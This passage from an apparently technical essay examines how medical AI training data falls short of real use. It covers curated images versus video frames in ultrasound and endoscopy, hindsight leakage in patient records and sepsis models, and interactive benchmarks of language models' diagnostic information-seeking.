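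Some of SonoNet's apparent false alarms were correct. Many frames labelled "background" showed a standard view as well as the saved frames did, but the sonographer hadn't saved them. So an unsaved frame isn't necessarily a poor one, and the reported precision is a lower bound. The researchers also had SonoNet pick the best frame of each standard view from 110 complete recordings, and two clinicians judged about 90% of its choices correct. The paper includes no test of the network without the background category, so it describes a solution but doesn't measure how much harm leaving out those frames would have done.

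### A liver detector retrained on its own errors

Tiyarattanachai, Apiparakoon and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring the harm in *The feasibility to use artificial intelligence to aid detecting focal liver lesions*. They wanted a program that would mark tumours, cysts and other lesions during a liver scan. They trained a detector on about 25,500 saved ultrasound images, a third of which showed lesions. Then they ran it on 228 recordings of entire examinations, in which about 11% of the 1.6 million frames showed a lesion.

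The detector often failed when a lesion looked faint. This happened when the ultrasound beam crossed only the lesion's edge, when the probe was moving fast, or when a shadow covered part of the view. The detector also marked blood vessels, the stomach, fibrous tissue and uneven patches of normal liver as lesions. Tiyarattanachai and colleagues note that radiologists don't routinely save frames like these, although they are common during a scan.

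The researchers collected the frames on which the detector had failed and trained it further on those. This resembles the driving experiments in which a teacher corrected the learner's own mistakes. The detector faced covariate shift, but its errors couldn't compound, because a human operator controlled the recording and missing a lesion in one frame had no effect on which frame came next.

The paper's counts give only a minimum for how often the first detector failed. It lists 28,443 difficult frames with lesions and 27,163 without, but these are the frames the team used for retraining, apparently after removing near-duplicates. The detector missed the lesion in at least 16.5% of the frames that contained one, and gave a false alarm on at least 1.9% of the others. At 30 frames per second, 1.9% is about one false alarm every two seconds. The miss rate is less serious than it looks, because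 a lesion stays in view for many frames and the program has several chances to catch it.

The retrained detector found 114 of 127 lesions, or 89.8%, in recordings from 175 other patients. Radiologists who watched the same recordings found 70.9%, and other doctors found 29.1%. The detector gave false alarms on a median of 0.7% of the frames in each video.

Tiyarattanachai and colleagues report no results for the first detector on those 175 recordings, so the study doesn't show how much the retraining helped. The saved images came from several Thai hospitals, whereas all the recordings, including the test recordings, came from one. The second round of training therefore added unsaved frames and also exposed the detector to that hospital's patients and machines.

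A change of hospital alone can make a large difference to the share of lesions a detector finds. The team's earlier detector, described in *Development and validation of artificial intelligence to detect and diagnose liver lesions* (2021), was trained and tested on saved images. It found 87.0% of lesions in one test set and 75.0% in images from two other hospitals.

### Good and poor views of the same spot

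The most informative experiment concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the lower oesophagus changes and becomes more likely to develop cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies so that doctors can find early cancer or the abnormal growth that precedes it (neoplasia), which is often hard to see. Before saving an image, an expert washes off the mucus, inflates the oesophagus to smooth out its folds, and steadies the camera.

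Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, trained a detection system on images that clinicians at 15 specialist hospitals had chosen to save. The methods section lists 1,102 images, but the abstract lists 1,011. They tested the system on frames from videos of 117 other patients, 61 with neoplasia and 56 without. For each patient, they chose one good, one moderate and one poor frame of the same position in the oesophagus. The worse frames had more mucus, less inflation, poorer light or more blur.

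The table gives the results in percentages. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detected, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly identified as healthy. AUC is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a random frame with neoplasia than to a random one without it, so guessing would give 50%. The first three columns of results are for the system trained on saved images, and the last two show the AUC after changes to its training and design.

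| Test frames | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | AUC, video frames | AUC, all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85 | 67 | 83 | 87 | 92 |
| Moderate | 62 | 78 | 80 | 85 | 93 |
| Poor | 47 | 83 | 71 | 76 | 85 |

Of the 61 patients with neoplasia, the original system missed about 9 on the good frames, 23 on the moderate ones and 32 on the poor ones. It also gave fewer false alarms as the frames got worse. Jong and colleagues speculate that the system classified blurred or badly lit frames as healthy because it had not been trained on any such images of neoplasia, and blur and bad light aren't themselves signs of disease. This is the wrong direction to err, because the system would give the fewest warnings when the endoscopist's own view was worst.

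Much of the first drop in sensitivity seems to be a calibration problem. Between good and moderate frames, sensitivity fell by 23 points but AUC by only 3. The system still ranked suspicious frames above healthy ones almost as well as before, but its scores had shifted downwards, so a lower alarm threshold would probably have recovered much of the lost sensitivity. On poor frames, AUC fell by another 9 points, which changing the threshold could not fix.

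### What the video frames added

Ideally, the researchers would have added training images from ordinary hospitals, but neoplasia of this kind is too rare there. Instead, they used frames from expert videos of the same patients who had supplied the saved images. A video includes the views before and after each still that an endoscopist chooses to keep. The researchers still selected the video sequences carefully and made sure that neoplasia was visible in every frame they labelled as showing it.

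Training on these frames raised AUC by 4 or 5 points at each level of quality, although the gain on the poor frames was not statistically significant. From good to poor frames, sensitivity now fell by only 11 points, compared with 38 for the original system, but AUC still fell by 11 points, compared with 12. The video frames therefore seem mainly to have stopped the system from treating a poor view as a sign of health. Its ability to tell diseased tissue from healthy tissue still dropped almost as much on poor frames as before.

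The video frames outnumbered the saved images by about 11 to 1, so the gain might have come from the larger training set. To check this, Jong and colleagues trained another version on only as many video frames as there were saved images. They report a comparable trend and conclude that the variety of the frames probably mattered more than their number.

Changing the pretraining images helped just as much on the poor frames. Developers usually pretrain an image model on everyday photographs before training it on medical images. When Jong and colleagues instead pretrained theirs on GastroNet-5M, a collection of over 5 million unlabelled endoscopic images, AUC rose to 95% on good frames, 89% on moderate ones and 76% on poor ones. Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett’s neoplasia* that the collection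 covers about 500,000 procedures. That is about ten images per procedure, so it probably consists largely of images that clinicians saved. If so, a very large and varied collection of saved images can make up for some of what a small, tidy one lacks.

The third change was a newer network design, which by itself lowered AUC on the poor frames to 64%. It worked well when combined with the other two changes, perhaps because such networks need a lot of data. The system with all three changes had a sensitivity of 88% on good frames, 87% on moderate ones and 78% on poor ones. Many of the poor frames must therefore have contained enough information to detect the disease, so poor visibility can't fully explain the original system's misses.

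Jong and colleagues tried creating poor images artificially, which would take less work than collecting video. They blurred their saved images and changed the lighting, much as Pomerleau had shifted his road images, but this brought no substantial improvement. Software can't realistically add mucus to an image or make the oesophagus look collapsed.

Artificial damage looks more effective in *DepthPolyp* (Wu, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that outline polyps in the colon. Each outline was scored from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct one. Five models trained on clean images lost between 0.10 and 0.22 when the test images had blur, glare or uneven light. Adding damaged copies to the training images recovered part of the loss for every model, with little loss on clean images. But software had also created most of the damage in the test images, using the same kinds of effects,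 so the models had already trained on similar damage. The experiment also tests only image quality, since every image, clean or damaged, came from one that somebody had selected for a dataset.

Another option is to have the program reject poor images. Wong, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting*, cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had performed very well in the laboratory. In clinics it rejected 21% of images for poor quality, although human readers found them acceptable, and the rejections caused delays. Such a program still has to learn which images are too poor to use, and a collection of saved images has few examples of those.

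### Frame choice, skill and equipment

Experts also get blurred and badly lit views before they find a good one, but they don't save the poor ones. A less practised endoscopist may never get the good view at all, and a different machine may change how the same view looks. In the Barrett's experiment, each set of three frames came from one patient and one position, and the videos came from specialist hospitals. The drop in sensitivity therefore reflects views that occur in an expert's own examination, not differences between patients or hospitals.

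Jong and colleagues treat these views as a stand-in for what happens in ordinary hospitals, but that assumption is less certain. An expert's poor view may last half a second, with clear views before and after it. A novice might leave mucus in place for the whole examination, or never point the camera at part of the oesophagus. Both the training and test videos came from experts, so the experiment doesn't test how well the improved system would handle novices' videos.

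The researchers also picked the test frames by hand to represent three levels of quality. Their figures therefore show what happens on a poor frame, but not how often poor frames occur. The SonoNet researchers found that examinations contain many clear frames that nobody saved. A random sample from a whole examination would include these, along with clear frames of the wrong place. A model might handle blur well and still fail on a sharp picture of an organ missing from its training images.

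The follow-up study tests the effects of skill and equipment separately. It compares the group's earlier system, trained on about 14,000 high-quality images, with a successor called CADe 2.0. One test again uses good, moderate and poor frames of the same positions, this time from 122 patients. Another uses the good frames under 16 settings of the endoscope's image processor, which hospitals configure differently, often without the endoscopist's knowledge.

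| Test frames | Sensitivity, earlier system | Sensitivity, CADe 2.0 | Specificity, earlier system | Specificity, CADe 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 93% | 94% | 67% | 82% |
| Moderate | 75% | 82% | 72% | 84% |
| Poor | 61% | 78% | 77% | 89% |

As in the smaller experiment, the earlier system's sensitivity fell and its specificity rose as the frames got worse. It was trained on more than ten times as many saved images and pretrained on GastroNet-5M, but its sensitivity still fell by 32 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test frames, but it suggests that collecting more high-quality images doesn't solve the problem.

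CADe 2.0 did much better than its predecessor on poor frames, but it is unclear how much the 16,454 added video frames contributed. The researchers also changed the pretraining method and the network design, enlarged the dataset, simulated the processor settings during training, and made fuller use of the experts' uncertainty about where each lesion ended. They had tested these six changes separately in earlier studies, but not in this system.

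The processor test shows a problem that more varied frames from one machine might not fix. Across the 16 settings, the middle half of the earlier system's sensitivity scores ranged from 81% to 94%, even though the underlying images were identical. For CADe 2.0 the range was 89% to 92%, most likely because it had trained on simulated versions of these settings. Simulation is realistic here because the processor is software whose effects the researchers could reproduce exactly.

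### Stomach cancers on stills and on video

*An Optimal Artificial Intelligence System for Real-Time Endoscopic Prediction of Invasion Depth* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports the most dramatic numbers. Its models predicted whether an early stomach cancer that had already been found was still confined to the inner lining or had grown into the layer below. This affects treatment because doctors can often remove a shallow cancer through the endoscope, while a deeper one may require surgery.

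Kim and colleagues trained one model on still images. On 2,120 other stills, it had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 82.9%. When they ran it frame by frame on 67 video clips, specificity was 85.5%, but sensitivity dropped to 33.6%. A second model, trained on 354 clips, had a sensitivity of 82.3% and a specificity of 85.8% on the same 67 clips.

When the researchers averaged each model's output over a whole clip, the still-trained model correctly classified all 23 deep cancers but apparently only 11 of the 44 shallow ones. Its reported sensitivity was exactly 25%, which seems to be the share of shallow cancers it classified correctly, because 25% of 23 is not a whole number. If so, the model classified 56 of the 67 cancers as deep on video, and a doctor who relied on it might have recommended needless surgery.

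On unfamiliar frames, the Barrett's system erred towards the less serious diagnosis and the stomach model towards the more serious one. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained on saved images will err on the side of caution on other frames. Moving the stomach model's decision threshold would not have been enough to fix it, because its AUC on video was only 0.615.

The clips weren't difficult by the standards of a live examination. Each showed a single cancer in the centre of the picture. The researchers left out clips with bleeding or instruments in view, and kept only stretches in which another program had detected the cancer for more than five seconds. The model trained on still images failed on frames from a steady look at a known cancer, without the searching that comes before.

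Kim and colleagues changed the model as well as the training data, so video training may not account for the whole difference between 33.6% and 82.3%. The video model takes seven consecutive frames as input, about a quarter of a second, and has extra layers that combine them. Its advantage could come from training on video frames, from processing several frames at once, or from both. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to train the single-frame model on individual frames from the same clips.

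The design also suggests that the model learned a good deal from the stills. The video model reused the still-trained model's image-processing layers, which the researchers kept fixed, so only the later layers learned from video. The features learned from stills were therefore good enough for 83.7% accuracy on video once the later layers had been trained to interpret them. This resembles the pretraining result in Barrett's oesophagus, where ordinary endoscopic images were a good foundation for a system that still needed more specific training.

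The gain may be smaller elsewhere. All the material came from one hospital. The paper also lists 484 clips but only 81 cancers for the video model, so some cancers must have supplied several clips. Kim and colleagues don't state whether clips of the same cancer could appear in both training and testing. If any did, the video model had an unfair advantage.

### Information in movement

A saved image leaves out the neighbouring frames as well as the poor ones, and the neighbouring frames can change how the image is interpreted. In a liver scan, a cyst and a blood vessel seen in cross-section can look the same. Radiologists tell them apart by tilting the probe and watching how the shape changes, as Tiyarattanachai and colleagues explain. Their detector processed each frame separately and sometimes confused the two, even after training on video. Adding unsaved frames to the training data doesn't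 help with this if the model still processes them one at a time. More recent work such as *SpaceTime-SonoNet* (2026) classifies sequences of ultrasound frames for this reason.

Human experts also lose information when they see only the images a clinician saved. Day and colleagues asked five fetal heart specialists to review images from 48 pregnancies, half of them with a heart defect. For each pregnancy, the specialists reviewed the stills a sonographer had saved and, separately, short video clips that an AI program had chosen from another scan of the same fetus. When the researchers counted uncertain answers as normal, the specialists detected 64% of the defects from the stills and 86% from the clips. The difference in specificity (88% against 84%) was not statistically significant.

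The clips had advantages besides movement. Each view had up to nine clips but at most one still, and for some views the sonographer had saved none. Reviewing the clips took a median of 3.75 minutes, compared with 1 minute for the stills and an estimated 20 minutes for a full recording. The clips were also a selection, made by a program that looked for high-quality frames and kept the 2.5 seconds on either side.

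Movement also affects how steady a program's output is, and a warning that flickers on and off is easy to ignore. In a further test on 428 expert videos, CADe 2.0 had a sensitivity of 96% when a warning had to last one second to count, against 87% for its predecessor. When the warning had to last four seconds, the figures were 82% and 54%. The stomach models differed in a similar way. The output of the model trained on stills varied about three times as much within a clip as the video model's.

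### Tests during live examinations

All these comparisons used recordings. Trials with live patients usually compare clinicians who have AI assistance with clinicians who don't. These trials can show that a system is useful, but they don't compare training on saved images with training on video.

The best evidence is for colonoscopy, where the programs look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) describes a trial in 12 English hospitals in which the share of patients with a detected adenoma rose from 48.4% to 56.6% with AI. In another trial, at six centres, the share rose from 32.4% to 39.9%. According to the review, the benefit isn't consistent across patient groups and outcomes.

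Results for the stomach are mixed. *Endoscopic Diagnosis of Chronic Atrophic Gastritis and Early Gastric Cancer* (2026) reports that in the largest trial, with 29,514 patients, doctors found tumours or precancerous growths in 1.42% of patients with AI and 1.25% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. It also reports a meta-analysis of 11 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 57%. *AI Revolution in Upper GI* (2026) describes a trial of a video-based system in which more than 1,800 patients had two examinations in a row, one with AI and one without. The first examination missed 6.1% of the growths when it used AI and 27.3% when it did not. These percentages are based on few cases. Among growths of up to 10 millimetres, the first examination missed 3 of 32 with AI and 11 of 26 without it.

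Some stomach systems also warn the endoscopist about areas the camera hasn't covered. In one randomised trial that Su and colleagues describe, these warnings reduced the share of sites missed from 22.5% to 5.9%. In the 29,514-patient trial, the average number of missed areas fell from 2.52 to 1.07, but without a clear increase in confirmed growths. Better coverage is still necessary, since no detector can find a lesion that never appears on the screen. Tiyarattanachai and colleagues make the same point about their liver program, which they tested on scans that other people had already done.

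*Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus* (2026) describes a pilot study in Barrett's oesophagus that tested a system on 20 patients during live procedures. The system correctly classified nine of the ten patients with neoplasia. But it analysed still images that the endoscopist took during the procedure, according to *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* (2026). Because a person chose the images, the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle views the endoscopist didn't capture. The developers of CADe 2.0 have begun a live study at several hospitals.

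Ultrasound has fewer live trials. *Artificial intelligence in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which non-experts detected more liver cancers with AI, with a similar rate of false alarms. In an earlier randomised trial of 78 pregnancies, Day and colleagues tested a program that labelled every frame and saved the standard views automatically. Scans became shorter and less mentally demanding for the sonographers, but the detection of heart defects didn't change significantly.

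Wong and colleagues ran a much smaller test in Copenhagen, with two pregnant volunteers and six medical students. Four of the students used a program that indicated whether the current frame was a standard view. They said it helped them recognise a good view, but they had trouble finding one and moved the probe around blindly until the program responded. Three of them asked for help with where to move the probe next. A program that could give this help would probably need training on recorded probe movements. The program they used also took more than a second per frame, though the students thought a faster version would only partly help.

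## Information that was known only afterwards

While a saved image shows less than the clinician saw, a closed patient record includes hindsight information, meaning facts that nobody had when the doctors were deciding what to do. A model that learns to rely on these facts won't have them when a hospital uses it.

Most of them can be detected by checking whether the hospital's system stored each input after the decision was made. If it did, the model shouldn't be given that input. The same rule applies to edits. If a doctor enters one diagnosis on Monday and replaces it on Friday, a model that makes a prediction on Tuesday should get Monday's version.

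*Label leakage unmasked* defines label leakage as the use of an input that derives or follows from the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Some leaks are hard to spot. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes training sets in which the records of patients with sepsis stop when the sepsis begins, while the other records run to the end of the hospital stay. Events that usually come shortly before discharge, such as taking a patient off a ventilator, then appear mainly in the records without sepsis. A model can use these events to tell the two groups apart without learning anything about infection.

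### One patient's billing codes

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis. The patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest several days later, and dies. American hospitals describe each stay with standard diagnostic codes, largely for billing, and staff finalise them only after the stay ends.

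Suppose a model has to estimate on the first day how likely this patient is to die. It would have only the code for abdominal pain, which many people who recover also have. But a training example built from the closed record includes the appendicitis, the shock and the cardiac arrest. The model learns from it that cardiac arrest often precedes death, which doesn't help it estimate the risk on the first day.

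Ramadan and colleagues trained three common types of model on such codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and covered 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. The best model had an AUC of 0.976, meaning that it gave a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor 97.6% of the time. Published models that used many more kinds of information from the same database did less well.

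The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care. In the best model, the code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, which would raise a patient's risk from 2% to about 82%. Another model relied partly on a code for a minor injury to the surface of the eye. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors may record such minor problems when a patient has no more serious ones, so the code is a sign of stability.

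Testing on new patients doesn't expose this kind of error. Ramadan and colleagues tested on later admissions and removed anyone who had also appeared in the training data, which are normally good precautions. But the test records were closed too, so they contained the same kind of information, known only afterwards. By contrast, a detector trained on saved images fails visibly when researchers run it on video.

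The practice is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 frequently cited studies that built prediction models from MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of these, 92 predicted something about the patient's current admission, and 37 of those used that admission's diagnostic codes as inputs, even though the documentation of both databases warns against it.

Some of the 37 models may still be useful. Some codes describe long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which the doctors probably knew about from the start, and the review didn't measure how much each model depended on its codes. The experiment also doesn't show how much hindsight added to the 0.976. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a second model trained only on the codes available at the time, but MIMIC doesn't include when each code was entered.

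Hospitals also mark which conditions were present on admission, but staff add these marks after they assign the codes, so using them to pick out the safe codes also relies on hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using storage times instead, and fixing the moment of prediction before choosing any inputs.

### Orders that reveal a suspicion

An input can be available in time and still add little to what the doctors know. When a patient comes to the emergency department with chest pain, a doctor may order a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle. A model may learn that patients with such an order are more likely to be having a heart attack, but this is true only because doctors order the test when they suspect one.

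Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how much a model can learn from what clinicians do, without any measurements of the patient. They used 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. For each stay, the model had the patient's demographic details, some information about the hospital, and a list of charges from the first day. The charges show whether someone ordered a blood test, but not the result.

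This model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that used full records, including notes, vital signs and test results. The AUCs were 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days, and 0.82 and 0.86 for stays of a week or more. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with scores similar to this one's may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", meaning that their predictions may reflect suspicions the clinicians already have.

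That is plausible, but the doctors' orders account for only part of the 0.89. Demographic and hospital details alone provided most of the predictive power. A charge for a drug or a procedure is also evidence of how ill the patient is, regardless of what the doctor suspected. The published model came from two hospitals with different patients, so the comparison is rough. In one respect it understates how well charges can predict, because a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of charges.

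Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, on average, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual time. A blood test in the middle of the night often means that somebody is worried about the patient, so the timing of a test can predict survival better than its result.

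This becomes a problem if the model is meant to change what doctors do. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still rate the patient as high-risk because the test was ordered. The order is hindsight information for a model that helps decide whether to test, but not for one that helps choose a treatment after the test. Developers therefore have to specify which decision a model should inform before they can apply the storage-time rule.

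### Sepsis alerts before anyone suspects sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, so an alert is most useful before doctors have recognised the condition. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, released a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors may already be giving because they suspect sepsis.

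Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well Epic's sepsis model worked before treatment began, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used the records of 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the model was 62% accurate with data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% accurate with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in different clinical workflows and reported benefits for patients.

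Epic's second version, released in 2022, does much better on this kind of test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. They then moved the cut-off back to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate blood test. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, so the second version doesn't seem to depend much on those orders. It still gives many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis.

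*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent results with the same version. They ran it on 198,494 visits to a group of hospitals in the Boston area without showing clinicians the scores. Under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, discarding every score after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference. Discarding every score after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

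The model may have relied on lactate tests, or on whatever else happens around the time that doctors order them. Or the restricted analysis may have covered a sicker group of patients, in which sepsis is harder to pick out. The area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when more of the alarms are correct and when sepsis is more common, went up from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis. That would be odd if the model had simply got worse. Wong, Currey and colleagues tried the lactate cut-off separately at their four health systems and found a drop of at most 0.02.

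Neither study removes everything clinicians contribute. The second version's inputs still include medicines, procedures and diagnoses. The outcome's definition also depends on what clinicians do. Wong, Currey and colleagues count a patient as possibly infected only if someone orders a culture and the patient receives antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody recognised or treated would be labelled as not having it.

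The official time of onset can also be late. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3. An alert that comes an hour before the official onset may therefore be several hours too late to help. However, the clinicians read prepared summaries, which may have made the decision easier than it was on the ward.

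### Cases written by someone who knows the ending

A written case can contain hindsight even when every fact in it was available before the diagnosis. Its author knows how the case ended, and tends to keep the findings that mattered and drop the rest. Each fact passes the storage-time rule, but nobody could have made that selection at the time. The selection gives a model reading the case a hint about what is relevant, and a model trained on many such cases gets little practice in deciding what to ask.

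Sometimes the text contains the answer. Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025), in *CUPCase*, used a language model to remove the diagnosis from 3,562 published case reports. When they checked 35 of the results, five still included the diagnosis. After a second round of removal, none of the 35 cases in a new sample did.

The same study has some evidence that models can diagnose a case without the full report. GPT-4o picked the right diagnosis from four options 87.9% of the time when given the whole report, and 76.8% of the time when given only the first fifth of the text. Case reports usually follow the order of events, so this is roughly a test of early diagnosis. But the right answer was always among the options, and whoever wrote the opening paragraphs already knew how the case ended.

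The results for free answers are weaker than they look. Perets and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o scored 67.7% with the first fifth of the text and 76.4% with all of it. But the wrong options in the multiple-choice test, which the researchers had picked for being close to the right answer, averaged between 68% and 69.5% on the same measure. We might therefore expect a score of about 67.7% from a model that usually names a related but incorrect disease.

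### Making the model ask

Interactive tests give the model a short opening description and make it request everything else. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such test, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the model being tested asks a specific question or orders a specific test.

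At first the gatekeeper answered "not available" when someone requested a test that wasn't in the published case. This was a clue, because it showed that the real doctors had ordered different tests. So Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper invent plausible results instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of the cases, spending an average of $7,850 per patient on simulated visits and tests. Twenty-one general physicians solved an average of 20% of the 56 most recent cases. They could not use search engines or consult specialists, and the journal chooses its cases for their difficulty, so their score is a poor guide to everyday practice. Nori and colleagues also built a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. With o3, the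 most accurate version of this system solved 85.5% of the cases, at $7,184 per patient.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. Using the panel raised the accuracy of different companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points without further training. Those models could ask better questions than they did by default, whatever they had learned from.

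*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) tests the same models with and without the complete case, a comparison SDBench doesn't make. It uses roughly a thousand published case reports. In one condition, the model questions and examines a simulated patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests, and then gives a final diagnosis. In another, it gets all the information at once. The table shows how often each model's first choice was exactly right.

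| Model | Provisional diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10% | 16% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% |

Every model did at least about twice as well with full information. The models averaged only 5.5 to 8.9 actions per case. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures, and it attributed 348 to poor initial hypotheses, 291 to settling on a diagnosis too early, and 90 to inadequate tests.

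Some of the gap probably comes from the test itself. If a model ordered a standard laboratory test that the case report didn't mention, it got a normal result, which could wrongly rule out the correct diagnosis. Imaging that the report didn't mention came back as "not available". The case reports were public, so a model may have recognised some of them from the full text but not from a few opening lines. Chiu and colleagues ran each model only once. They had no doctors take the test, so we don't know how large the gap would be for a doctor.

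Language models often do worse when information arrives over many turns of a long conversation. A useful control would be to give a fresh copy of the model, in a single message, all the facts that the first model obtained by asking. If the copy did equally well, the problem would be what the first model had asked, whereas a much better result would show that the problem was getting the facts through a conversation.

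The broadest of these studies is Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. They tested 32 models on 20 complex cases of blood cancer. A haematologist wrote the cases from scratch so that no model could have seen them. Each case has three rounds, from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment, and the model can request one item at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score for diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and treatment, at 68.1%, compared with an average of 56.3%.

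In each of the first two rounds, the models obtained about 57% of the available information. In the last round this fell to 26%, and several models requested only one or two items before answering. They often didn't request the genetic results that determine treatment. Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), but the extra information may not have caused the higher scores, because a more capable model may both make better requests and interpret the results better.

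Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by failing to seek information, not by lacking medical knowledge. Their design can't establish this, because no model received the complete case for comparison. The third round also required much more specific diagnoses than the first, so a model could go from correct to only partly correct without having become worse at anything.

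These scores are dated, and 68% is probably not a ceiling. Developers have released stronger models since the study, and within it, newer models did better than older ones. The best models also recovered well from mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight initially wrong or incomplete diagnoses by the last round, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

None of these tests shows that training data caused the difficulty. Braitsch and colleagues conjecture that training mostly on complete cases may contribute, as may the length of the conversations. To test the effect of the training data, someone would have to train two copies of a model on the same patients, one using the finished case reports and the other using each case in the order in which the doctors learned the facts, including the tests that found nothing. Both copies would then take an interactive test.

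### Copying an expert who can see more

A theoretical example gives a reason to take the conjecture seriously. A prize worth 1 is behind one of two closed doors. An expert can see through the doors and always opens the right one. The learner can't, but it can first look through a keyhole to find out where the prize is, for a penalty of 0.1.

The recordings show the expert opening the left door half the time and the right door half the time. The situation looks the same to the learner in every recording, so the best it can do as an imitator is to open each door half the time, which wins 0.5 on average. It would win 0.9 if it looked first, but the expert never looks because the expert doesn't need to. If the learner instead lost 10 for opening the wrong door, imitating the expert would lose 4.5 on average, and the learner would do better to walk away.

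A million more recordings would only confirm that the split is even. Corrections don't help either, though they did in the driving experiments. If the learner stops in front of the doors and asks the expert what to do, the expert will name a door and never recommend the keyhole.

In general, let s be the true state, which only the expert sees, and let h be everything the learner has observed so far. Write b(s | h) for the probability the learner should give to each state. The natural copy of the expert's policy π* is then

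π(a | h) = Σ b(s | h) · π*(a | s), summed over all states s.

The learner guesses the state and does what the expert would do there. This works well if b puts nearly all its probability on one state. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) measure the uncertainty at each step as 1 minus the largest probability in b, averaged over runs. They prove that if the total reward is at most 1, the learner falls short of the expert by at most twice the sum of these uncertainties. In front of the doors, the uncertainty is 0.5, so the loss can be at most 1, and it is actually 0.5.

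Unlike billing codes, which give the model hindsight it won't have in use, the inputs here contain no hindsight, but the actions the model has to copy depend on something it can't observe. Training material can have both faults. *daVinci-Dev* took file lists from finished diffs, so the input shows which files to edit, and the edits that follow are those of someone who knew where to look.

A doctor treating a patient doesn't know the diagnosis in advance, but a case report that leaves out the fruitless tests makes it look as if the doctor did and went straight to the test that settled the matter. Chiu and colleagues noticed that their models often ordered obscure investigations such as genetic tests, and thought that academic training material was the likely reason. We would expect this from models that copy reports in which such tests appear because they came back positive, but other explanations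 are possible.

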